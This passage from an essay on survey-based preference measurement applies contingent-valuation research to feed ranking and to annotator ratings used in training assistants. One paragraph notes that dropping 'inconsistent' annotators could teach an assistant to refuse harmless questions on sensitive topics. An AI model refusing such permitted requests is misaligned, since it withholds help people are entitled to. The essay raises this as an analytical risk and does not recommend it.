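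In this invented example, a user reads 40 posts in an evening, for three minutes each. The values are in arbitrary units.

| | One post | Forty posts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Value of the posts | 2 | 80 |
| Value of the best other use of the time | 1 | 100 |
| Gain or loss | +1 | −20 |

After reading 40 posts in two hours, the user can honestly say that each was worth the time, because there isn't much else to do with three minutes. But the user could have spent the full two hours having dinner with a friend, which is worth far more than what they could do in 40 separate three-minute breaks. The evening would get a perfect score in the survey even though the user regrets it.

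This can happen without the moreish content described earlier, since the user enjoys the last post as much as the first. The phrase "worth your time" doesn't specify a comparison. The answer is yes if the alternative is another three minutes on the phone, but no if it is closing the app and going out. The user can choose either comparison, much as the shoppers in Atlanta could think about birds or about percentages.

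Repetition can have the same effect. Each of ten videos about one election debate might be worth watching on its own, but all ten together are worth little more than the best one. If the user judges each video separately, the company will count the same benefit ten times.

Answers about individual items also give little information about how much people value them. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and that "worth your time" is a low bar that doesn't separate posts that are somewhat worth it from those that are very much worth it. YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options are positive, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Without some way to distinguish degrees of approval, a feed of barely acceptable posts could score as well as a feed of wonderful ones.

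### Better posts, same satisfaction

The evidence Cunningham and colleagues collect suggests that changes to a platform improve people's ratings of posts much more often than they improve people's opinion of the whole platform. The two should improve together if people's ratings of posts simply added up to their opinion of the platform.

Facebook once gave its ranking system a prediction of which posts people would dislike, based on signals such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the share they said helped them understand political issues rose by 3.9%. Answers to questions about specific experiences can also change. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of unflattering comparisons with other people fell by 2%.

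Users' overall judgments hardly move when platforms change their products. In 2018 Facebook made a very large change, rebuilding its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, and the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Other large-sample measurements of the same change found little or no significant effect on satisfaction with the feed. Hiding likes had no measurable effect on general well-being. One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is possible to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but quite difficult to make people feel better in general.

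This pattern could mean that good posts don't add up to a good evening, or that they do but the experiments were too small to show it. A typical ranking change replaces only some of the posts a person sees, and many other things affect how satisfied people are, so even a real improvement would change the overall answer only slightly.

By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect a shift of 0.01. Small changes in satisfaction are also hard to detect. If 30% of people normally give the top answer, a 0.5% relative increase raises the share to 30.15%, and detecting that reliably requires about 1.5 million answers per group. Cunningham and colleagues note that probably only the largest platforms can detect such changes.

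Low statistical power is therefore the better explanation for most of the null results on satisfaction, though not for all the evidence. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey should have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations, so any effect was probably tiny. But general well-being depends on health, money and family, so someone's feed could get a good deal better without changing it. The more relevant question here is how satisfied people were with their evening.

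A company could test directly whether gains on individual posts add up to a more satisfying session. It would make a large change to the ranking for a random group of users, then ask some people in both that group and the control group about single posts, and others about the whole session. It could use the answers about posts to predict satisfaction with the session, and check whether the reported satisfaction was significantly lower. Existing evidence isn't enough to tell, because the gains on individual posts and the flat satisfaction scores mostly come from different experiments.

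The timing of the question would also matter. Some platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one, so someone whose session was bad enough to make them quit the platform never answers. A survey of randomly chosen posts has a different bias, because a user who reads 90 posts is nine times as likely to be asked as one who reads 10. If long sessions contain many acceptable posts but leave people regretting the time, the average rating will be higher for posts than for sessions.

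### Good replies and bad conversations

The same problem could arise with assistants, though this is again an inference from how they learn. Suppose a student writing an essay asks for help ten times. Each time, the student prefers a finished paragraph to a hint, and so does a paid worker comparing the two. After ten such replies, the student has an essay but can't explain its argument. Training on each choice separately would reward all ten replies, even though the conversation as a whole didn't give the student what they wanted.

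To check whether this happens, a developer could have some people rate single replies from conversations with students, have others rate the same conversations as a whole, and then test what the students had learned. Even whole-conversation ratings might not be enough, since a student who has just received a finished essay may be delighted with it even if they learned little.

Reward models also have a scope problem. Under the formula given earlier, the difference between two scores depends only on how often people prefer one answer to the other, which is a poor guide to how much is at stake. If 95% of workers prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the scores differ by about 2.9. If 95% also prefer a reply with the right dose of a medicine to one with a dangerous dose, the difference is again about 2.9, although the spelling mistake is trivial and the wrong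 dose could kill somebody.

Workers' ratings of how strongly they prefer a reply can supply some of the missing information, but only if the ratings depend on the size of the harm. A scope test would show whether they do. One group could compare two pieces of business advice where the worse one would lose a firm $1,000, and another group could compare the same advice with a loss of $1 million. If both groups report equally strong preferences, the ratings, like the shoppers' answers about birds, don't reflect quantity.

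Carson and Czajkowski report that people routinely respond to a difference in quantity when they see both amounts side by side, because it is then easy to notice. They consider this weaker evidence than a test with separate groups, but add that shoppers in real markets usually compare things side by side too. Workers who saw the two losses together would probably treat the larger one as worse, whereas a user giving a thumbs-up sees only one reply. Developers could instead show people two complete conversations about the same problem and ask which one served the user better.

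## Whether people have a preference to report

Better questions help only if people have a view to report. Hausman's charge that respondents invent their answers on the spot is the deepest objection to surveys, because no incentive or correction factor can recover a preference that didn't exist before someone asked about it. But an answer can lack a ready-made preference behind it in several ways:

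- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.
- A constructed preference is a view that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- An attitude expression is a real like or dislike that the person has to translate into some other form, such as an amount of money.

The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training in the conference paper *Position*, and add that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

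People who give unstable answers may still have views. Someone may have several reasons for and against a policy, and answer according to the ones they happen to think of. Suppose a person would say yes 75% of the time. Asked twice, they would give the same answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who answers at random. It is hard to detect this difference by interviewing one person twice, but easy with a survey of a thousand such people. Constructed preferences can therefore be informative in aggregate, unless the wording of the question determines which reasons come to mind, in which case asking more people the same question repeats the error.

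### A feeling expressed in dollars

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued that respondents in contingent valuation surveys have a feeling about falcons or dolphins, not a price for them, and express that feeling on whatever scale the interviewer gives them.

In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Ritov, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged public problems, each presented as a headline with a one-sentence remedy. Some said how much they would pay. Others rated the problem's importance, their political support for the remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from donating. Across 37 problems, the ranking by dollars correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the other three rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reliability of the dollar ranking was only 0.87, so the other three matched it almost as closely as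 any ranking could.

Another experiment found the same pattern in a task that didn't measure willingness to pay. People eligible for jury service read about companies whose products had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it deserved to be punished, and some set a penalty in dollars. The dollar ranking correlated at 0.80 with outrage and 0.92 with punishment. The scales weren't interchangeable, however, because people set larger penalties for larger firms without being more outraged by them.

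On this account, we should expect people to be insensitive to scope, because they picture a typical case, such as a single bird covered in oil, and respond to that picture. The number of birds therefore hardly affects their answers.

The correlations alone don't prove the theory, because someone with ordinary economic preferences would also pay more to solve problems they thought important. A one-sentence description of a remedy is also very different from the 40-minute Alaska interview, although Kahneman and colleagues cite a study with five surveys of realistic length that found similar correlations. The better evidence comes from cases where dollar answers should differ from feelings but don't, as in the study of birds and oil ponds. The DDT survey is evidence against the theory, because people offered more for a larger clean-up.

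If the theory is right, it is a bigger problem for courts, which need an amount, than for feeds, which mainly need to rank items, because the different scales agreed well on the order. Feeds still have a problem, because people form attitudes towards things one at a time, usually by comparing each with others of its kind. A viewer might give a documentary five stars compared with other documentaries and a comedy four stars compared with other comedies, and still choose the comedy.

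### The same trouble in markets

Carson replies that the influences critics find in surveys also affect what people do in markets. Different ways of asking for a value produce different values, but marketing researchers and experimental economists find this too. Some of the variation is rational, he says, because question formats give people different incentives. He accepts that close enough inspection will show people making mistakes, but argues that at some point one has to decide whether to respect the choices they make in a setting designed to help them think carefully.

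This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace surveys with market behaviour, but it gives less support to the idea that people have a single value for researchers to find, because shoppers may also be constructing their preferences. The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is a good test case because researchers have measured it both with and without real money.

In a typical experiment, some people receive a coffee mug and say what they would take to part with it, while others say what they would pay to get one. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of this kind, on goods from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The ratio of WTA to WTP averaged 7.17, with a median of 2.60. It was higher the less the good resembled something people normally buy:

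| Type of good | Average ratio of WTA to WTP |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 |
| Getting money or goods sooner or later | 1.95 |

These averages are sensitive to a few extreme results, and Horowitz and McConnell left out one ratio of 2,858 that came from a study of contaminated food. But careless answers to hypothetical questions don't explain the gap. Ratios in experiments with real money weren't significantly different from those with hypothetical questions, and methods that gave people a reason to answer truthfully produced higher ratios. Students had lower ratios than the general public. The evidence on whether practice narrows the gap was mixed.

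### Substitutes and losses

In 1991 the economist Michael Hanemann showed that when a good has few substitutes, standard theory allows a large gap between what people would pay for it and what they would accept to give it up. If a shop sells the same mug for $5, nobody needs much more than $5 to give theirs up. A household's wealth limits what it can pay to keep something irreplaceable, such as Prince William Sound, but not what it might need in return for losing it. The pattern in the table fits this explanation.

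It has more trouble with the size of the gap. Suppose a household would pay $10 for a clear view of the mountains but would need $70 to give the view up, which is close to the average ratio. If it gave up the view for $70, it would be exactly as well off as before, so it should be willing to hand back the whole $70 to recover the view:

WTP with $70 more income = WTA = $70

Yet without the extra $70, the household would have paid only $10. The added income has raised its willingness to pay by $60, so it would be spending 86 cents of every extra dollar on the view. Even at the median ratio of 2.60, it would spend 62 cents. Hardly anyone spends extra money like that, so a lack of substitutes probably explains only part of the gap when the amounts are small compared with income.

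Loss aversion, from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, explains the mug results better. People judge changes relative to their current position, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. If losing a mug feels two or three times as bad as gaining one feels good, the ratio will be about 2 or 3, as it is for ordinary goods. The ratio of 10 for public goods needs a further explanation, such as a lack of substitutes or a refusal to treat nature as something for sale.

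A loss-averse person has preferences, but they depend on what the person already has. Such a person may demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get the same mug. They can give both amounts honestly and consistently, and neither amount is the one true value of the mug.

### One dollar or fifty-nine

In *Valuing Facebook* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports a survey in which some American users said how much they would pay for a month of Facebook and others said how much they would have to be paid to go without it for a month. The median answers were $1 and $59, a very large gap. Sunstein suggests that some people were protesting against paying for something that had always been free. The $59 answers could also reflect protest.

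Studies with real stakes suggest that the higher figure has some basis. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked Facebook users whether they would give up the service for a month in return for a stated payment, and enforced the choice for a few of them. The median user needed about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked users before the 2018 US midterm elections how much they would need to be paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and the median was $100.

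That last experiment also tested whether people knew what they were pricing. The researchers paid a random group to stay off Facebook for the four weeks, then asked both groups how much they would want to be paid to stay off for the next four. Those who had been away asked for up to 14% less than the others and reported slightly better well-being. So some of the original price came from a mistaken or outdated idea of life without Facebook, but most of it remained after people had tried it. Part of what remains may reflect the disadvantage of being the only one to leave, which the experiments on collective traps described earlier were meant to isolate.

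### Asking about a new feature or a lost one

The implications for product surveys are an inference from these results. Suppose a company has two designs for its feed and shows each one to half its users.

| | Users who have design A | Users who have design B |
|---|---|---|
| Would need each month to give up their design | $6 | $6 |
| Would pay each month for the other design | $2 | $2 |

If the company surveys users of A, they will want to keep A, and if it surveys users of B, they will want to keep B, because each group favours what it already has. The company could easily misread many complaints about a redesign as evidence that the old version was better, or a lukewarm response to a proposed feature as evidence that nobody would miss the feature if it were added and later removed.

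The right question depends on the decision. A company that plans to remove a feature should ask the people who use it what losing it would mean to them, because they are the ones affected. To choose between designs A and B for future users, it could start new users on one at random, let them try the other, and then ask which they want to keep. The order might still affect each person's answer, but random assignment would balance that effect across the group.

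Behaviour has the same bias towards the status quo. In the earlier Meta example, far more people hid like counts when that was the default. Loss aversion may explain some of that difference, though many people may not have noticed the setting.

### The same greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100

RLHF depends on the assumption that annotators, the people who judge an assistant's replies, have preferences about them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the judgments. They divide responses into four kinds:

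| Kind of response | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

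Four checks have been proposed for telling whether an annotator's answers reflect a real preference. Temporal consistency means that an annotator gives the same item a similar score on different occasions. Framing consistency means that rewording the question without changing its meaning doesn't change the score. Order consistency means that swapping the position of two replies doesn't change which one wins. Cross-item consistency means that an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value don't contradict each other.

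None of the checks can detect when annotators understand the question differently but each apply their own understanding consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To find such differences, developers have to interview annotators or compare how groups use the scale.

The temporal check used PRISM, a dataset in which people score replies from AI models. Among 683 pairs of closely matching items scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. Fewer than half of those 136 involved the same reply, and people can reasonably score different replies differently. Only 44 had the same prompt, reply and model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps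 because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares don't show how common each kind is, because the sample contains only inconsistent answers. The classification also relied on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that follows almost directly from their judgment that nobody has preferences about greetings.

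### When rewording averages out

The framing check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of requests to have the same meaning in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in about 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to boost its output by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

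For training, it matters whether such swings cancel out:

| Pair of equivalent requests | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent in both cases. With the app requests, the errors were equal in both directions, so averaging many people's ratings would remove most of the error. With the reactor requests, the second wording lowered the average rating by 15 points, and recruiting more annotators wouldn't correct that shift. Arguably, the two reactor requests aren't quite equivalent, since the second sounds more like an attempt to generate power. A single researcher decided which requests counted as equivalent, and only seven pairs were available in total.

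### Who counts as inconsistent

To see whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on a request, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they would if the theme didn't matter. Most people's ratios were below 1, so their ratings were more consistent than chance. People with ratios below the median also rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

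The researchers then simulated small panels. For each request, they repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the request as harmful if most rated it above 50. The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. According to its appendix, 17 requests changed verdict when only the more consistent half of annotators could serve on panels, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 would be about 11%, and the published percentage may combine both counts. Either way, the choice of annotators changed a substantial number of verdicts, though the dataset concentrates on requests that people disagree about, where verdicts flip most easily.

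More seriously, the ratio may penalise careful people. Suppose five privacy requests range from how a school stores grades to where a particular child lives. One annotator rates all five at 80, and another rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100. The first annotator scores as perfectly consistent and the second as erratic, although the second may have noticed that the requests differ. This could also explain part of the link with severity, if some people rate everything on an alarming topic as dangerous.

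Dropping "inconsistent" annotators could therefore remove random answers, but it could also teach an assistant to refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people.

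Repeating identical items is a fairer test, because the annotator has no good reason to change the answer much. It is also inexpensive, since repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The paper recommends placing at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that annotators don't just repeat a score they remember.

### Ratings, comparisons and wording

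Even people who answer carefully may answer differently when the format of the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they rejected. These preference reversals matter for training assistants because developers collect both ratings and comparisons.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate single replies from 1 to 7 and separately choose the better of two replies or call them equal. The ratings and the direct choice disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That seems close to the 67% expected from picking at random among the three answers.

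The disagreement between ratings and direct comparisons is less alarming than it sounds, because ties count as disagreements. People gave many replies a perfect 7, and if two replies both get a 7 but one wins the direct comparison, the rating scale may have been too coarse to show the difference. People also disagree with each other when they answer the same question. In a separate check of direct comparisons, one person's choice matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called it a tie. Still, some of the conflict seems to come from the question format. In some cases, annotators gave higher ratings to replies packed with information but cared more about accuracy when comparing two replies side by side.

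The format of the final test also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of several replies. When people compared the selected replies directly, the version trained on comparisons beat the original assistant's win rate by 11.2 points and the version trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated the replies instead, the comparison version led by 4 points and the ratings version by 5.

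Small changes of wording can shift comparisons too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and showed them pairs of short routes. A route could score well so far but leave the vehicle badly placed to reach its goal. Some people were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others were asked which path had better immediate outcomes. The second wording moved choices towards routes with more points so far. The effect was small, each wording was tested on only nine people, and another wording about good decision-making had no significant effect. Since everyone had learned the same scoring rules, the wording must have changed how people applied the goal, not the goal itself.

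Annotators' choices can also depend on what they believe about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared videos of a self-driving car, and their choices changed when the researchers had first shown them clips of it driving safely or unsafely.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see an opportunity in this. If a developer needs to know which reply is more accurate, asking about accuracy is better than asking about preference and hoping that people interpret "preference" the same way.

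### A number on the screen

Recommender systems can also influence the ratings they learn from. Many services show a predicted rating before the user tries an item. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered that prediction. Each extra star in the prediction raised people's ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. This happened with television shows and jokes that people had just finished, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation.

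The effect persisted when people spent real money. When they could buy songs at a price they named, an extra star in the predicted rating raised the amount they would pay by almost 20%, even after they had listened to a sample.

The effect makes a recommender system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a film three stars, but the service predicts four. After seeing the prediction, the user gives it 3.35. The service records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1 and trains on a rating that its own mistake has inflated. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings produced no detectable bias, so a service might avoid the bias by keeping the list and dropping the number. Showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

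Clicks depend on layout as well as taste, so companies should not ignore people's answers and rely on clicks instead. Adomavicius and colleagues note that search users concentrate their clicks on the first few results, so moving an item up the page can win it more clicks without any change in taste. Purchases have a similar weakness, since people buy things before they know whether they like them, and confirmed buyers leave plenty of one-star reviews. Autoplay and default settings affect behaviour without anyone forming a preference.

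Companies can test both kinds of evidence by changing something that shouldn't matter. They can swap the positions of two posts for a random half of users, or reword a question for a random half of respondents. If people favour the bicycle repair guide over the political quarrel wherever it appears on the screen and however the question is worded, they probably do prefer it.

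## Tests of whether a measure is valid

Economists and platforms can't directly observe what something is worth to a person, so they can't check a survey answer against the truth. Economists have instead settled on several partial tests, most of them adapted from psychology. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes validity from reliability. A valid measure has little bias, or systematic error, and a reliable one has little random variation.

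### Five ways to check an answer

Content validity means that a survey asks about the right thing and people understand it. No statistic measures this, so somebody has to read the questionnaire and the records of the pretests. Arrow and colleagues give the example of a survey about a chemical leak into a river. If the survey doesn't mention how long the chemical takes to break down, some people may imagine a week of pollution and others a decade, so they will be valuing different leaks. The bird survey in Atlanta arguably failed this test, because its percentages made three very different plans look alike.

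A measure has construct validity if answers vary as theory and earlier research predict. Scope tests check for this, as does the simpler test of whether fewer people say yes at higher prices. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 articles and found that in 22% of comparisons between prices, a larger share of people said yes at the higher price. Chance could explain most of these failures, because on average only 71 people saw each price. If true support were 40% at one price and 35% at the next, samples of 71 would put them in the wrong order about 27% of the time.

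Theory is less clear about how income should affect willingness to pay. Critics of contingent valuation argued that nature is a luxury, so willingness to pay for it should rise faster than income. Carson replies that economists define luxuries by how much people buy when they can choose the quantity, and nobody can choose the quantity of a public good. He says that under most plausible assumptions, willingness to pay should rise considerably more slowly with income than the quantity people would choose to buy. A survey can therefore fail a construct test because the tester's prediction was wrong.

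Convergent validity means that two methods of measuring the same value agree. Criterion validity means that an answer matches something presumed to be true, such as a real payment or a binding vote. A 1979 study of goose-hunting permits by Bishop and Heberlein, summarised by Johnston and colleagues, shows the difference. Hunters' stated willingness to pay was similar to an estimate based on their travel costs, so the two methods converged. But both figures were below the cash prices at which hunters actually sold their permits. Some of that shortfall is the usual gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. Stated selling prices, which are directly comparable with the actual ones, were about 60% too high.

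Finally, a reliable survey gives similar results when researchers repeat it. Johnston and colleagues cite four such studies, published between 1989 and 2015, and conclude that stated preference data are reliable. This is the least controversial of the five tests, but passing it gives the least reassurance that a survey is valid. If shoppers in Atlanta offered $80 every year regardless of how many birds a plan would save, the survey would be reliable but useless for deciding how many birds to save.

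### Surveys against markets and ballots

The largest convergent test, a 1996 meta-analysis by Carson and three colleagues, covered 83 studies with 616 comparisons between survey estimates from contingent valuation and estimates based on behaviour, such as travel costs and house prices. On average, the survey estimate was 0.89 times the behavioural one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.96.

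The average ratio understates the disagreement between the survey and behavioural estimates. The median was 0.75, so in half the comparisons the survey estimate was at least a quarter below the behavioural one. Averaging ratios gives extra weight to high ones. For example, if one survey gives half the behavioural estimate and another gives double, the errors are equally large in proportion, but the average ratio is 1.25. The correlation between the two was fairly high, at 0.78. But a high correlation is easier to get when the goods vary widely in value, because even a crude method would give different values to a fishing trip and a major health risk.

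Carson also reports clear publication bias. Published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which he attributes to economists' opposite expectations about the result. He warns that either side could pick studies to support its position. The average of 0.89 therefore partly reflects what researchers and journals found worth publishing.

The payment experiments described earlier, which found a median ratio of 1.35, compared answers with cash payments, and many of them told people that nothing was at stake. The meta-analysis compared answers with estimates that have errors of their own, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The safest conclusion is that surveys about goods people use give values of roughly the right size.

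Ballots are a better benchmark for public goods, because voters face a real tax and can't leave others to pay it. The close matches with ballot measures mentioned earlier are the strongest evidence for surveys, but there are few of them. Johnston and colleagues cite three studies that used real votes as the criterion, and conclude that hypothetical bias isn't universal. Carson notes that opinion polls close to an election usually predict well too, because people have by then heard most of what they will hear, but a survey about an unfamiliar place in Alaska has no campaign before it. Johnston and colleagues also note that decision-makers who already have a real vote or payment to go by may not need the survey.

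### From strict rules to the weight of evidence

In 1993 Arrow and colleagues on the NOAA panel described an ideal survey. It would use a random sample and pose its question as a vote. Designers would also test the effect of photographs, remind respondents of their budgets and of similar places that were still undamaged, and ask them why they voted as they did. When the choice of method was unclear, designers should take the option that gave the lower value. The panel also hoped that both sides in a lawsuit would approve the survey's main features in advance.

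The panel named five faults that would lead it to judge a survey's findings unreliable: high non-response, answers that varied too little with scope, respondents who didn't understand the task, respondents who didn't believe that nature would recover as described, and votes that respondents didn't explain by referring to the plan's cost or value.

Johnston and colleagues revised this advice after two more decades of research:

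| Issue | Arrow and colleagues, 1993 | Johnston and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| How to reach people | Usually face to face; mail surveys are unlikely to be reliable | No single best method; internet surveys are acceptable, telephone surveys need caution |
| WTP or WTA | WTP, because it is lower | Depends on the decision and on whether a workable question about WTA is possible |
| Form of the question | A vote at a given cost, with the option of not answering | Preferably one yes-or-no choice that people believe may affect the outcome and what they pay |
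| Non-response | A high rate makes the results unreliable | The rate is a poor guide to bias, so researchers should study who is missing |
| Insensitivity to scope | Makes the results unreliable | Counts against a survey, but can have legitimate causes |
| Overall verdict | One serious departure from the guidelines can suggest unreliability | No single test decides |

The last row shows the most important change. Weighing all the evidence is better science, since a good survey can fail one test by chance. It is also an easier standard to meet, because researchers can nearly always point to another test the survey passed. The 12 people who wrote the guidance include Hanemann, who worked on the Alaska survey, and most of them do this kind of research themselves. They add that some bias is tolerable and that how much depends on the decision, which is reasonable but leaves a lot to judgment.

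The panel also proposed that the government value a few standard oil spills, so that later surveys could ask whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing a standard one. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. Comparisons of assistants' replies use the same strength, although this link to AI training is an inference, since the panel was writing only about oil.

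### The same evidence, different verdicts

Three articles on contingent valuation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2012 show how far economists still disagreed after 20 years of tests. In one, Hausman recalled that in the 1990s he had been dubious about the method while his co-author Peter Diamond had thought it hopeless, and said he now agreed with Diamond. He pointed to hypothetical bias, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and embedding, which he expected to be the hardest problem to solve.

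Carson concluded that research had either settled the main objections in the method's favour or shown that the same behaviour is common in markets. But he says the worst surveys that use the method are among the worst surveys of any kind. To judge a survey, he would first read the questionnaire to check whether it presents a credible plan and enough information to decide on it.

The third article, *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012), reviewed the research between the two oil spills and offered readers a framework for judging validity themselves. Their view seems to have been closer to Carson's than to Hausman's. Carson cites them for the favourable comparison with ballots, and Johnston and colleagues cite them and Hausman as economists who reached opposite conclusions from the same scope tests.

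Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) soon replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?*. They accused him of reviewing the research selectively, but claimed only that the debate was still open. Whitehead (2013), a co-author of the reply, summarised its main points: hypothetical bias raises questions about incentives that surveys can help to answer, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is far from settled, and surveys tend to pass scope tests. He also rejected the adding-up test as the definitive test of validity. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016) agreed that the debate was open but emphasised the limitations of current methods.

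More tests probably won't end this dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what to do without a survey. Diamond and Hausman would rather leave a benefit out of the calculation than use a bad number, while Carson thinks that leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero. The survey number may be worse than none if people invent their answers, as Hausman believes, but almost any careful survey is better than zero if the answers are only moderately too high or too low.

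A platform has an easier choice because even without a survey it still has behavioural data. Survey answers are useful if they provide accurate information about users that clicks don't.

### Applying the tests to feeds and assistants

The table applies each test to a question asking whether a video was worth the user's time and to a choice between two replies from an assistant. These applications are inferences from the economic tests, not an established procedure.

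| Test | Item-level survey | Assistant comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Ask users what they compared the video with when they answered | Ask people what they took "better" to mean |
| Construct validity | Add filler to a video and check that ratings fall | Add a factual error to the better reply and check that it wins less often |
| Convergent validity | Compare the answers with those to a differently worded question | Compare the choice with separate ratings of the two replies |
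| Criterion validity | Let users choose tomorrow's videos in advance, and hold them to it | Check which reply solved the problem, and ask again once the user knows |
| Reliability | Ask about the same video a week later | Repeat the same pair after many others |

Criterion validity is the hardest test to apply. Working code is a fairly good criterion for a programming answer, but no similar check exists for a sympathetic reply to someone grieving. Even users' binding choices of videos show only what they want when they plan ahead.

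### Treating value as hidden

Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt applied this kind of measurement theory to recommender systems in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). They treated an item's value to a user as a hidden quantity that affects clicks, likes and other actions, and estimated it from those actions with a statistical model. A company using this approach first has to define value, a decision that a formula with many hand-set weights can easily hide. They used the approach on data from millions of Twitter users.

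The method depends on an anchor, an action whose meaning is fairly clear. Twitter let users ask to see something less often, and hardly anyone would do that for content they valued. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose users see 10,000 posts and make this request for 100 of them. If they make it for one in 20 of the posts they don't value, there are 2,000 posts they don't value and 8,000 they do.

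Suppose users clicked on 30 of the 100 rejected posts and liked one. If those 100 are typical of all 2,000 unwanted posts, users clicked on about 600 unwanted posts and liked about 20.

| Action | Times users did it | Estimated number on unwanted posts | Share on posts they valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 3,000 | 600 | 80% |
| Like | 500 | 20 | 96% |

In this example, users valued 80% of posts whether or not they clicked on them, so a click is no evidence either way about value, while a like is good evidence of it. This gives the company a reason to weight likes above clicks, regardless of which action brings people back.

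The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about the anchor. People who ask to see less of a post may have looked at it for longer than usual or been unusually annoyed by it, in which case the 100 posts aren't typical. Someone who regrets a whole evening of videos may never have rejected any of them. The anchor is also a stated preference, so a method that appears to infer what users value from their behaviour depends on what some users said.

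### A survey chosen because it predicts return

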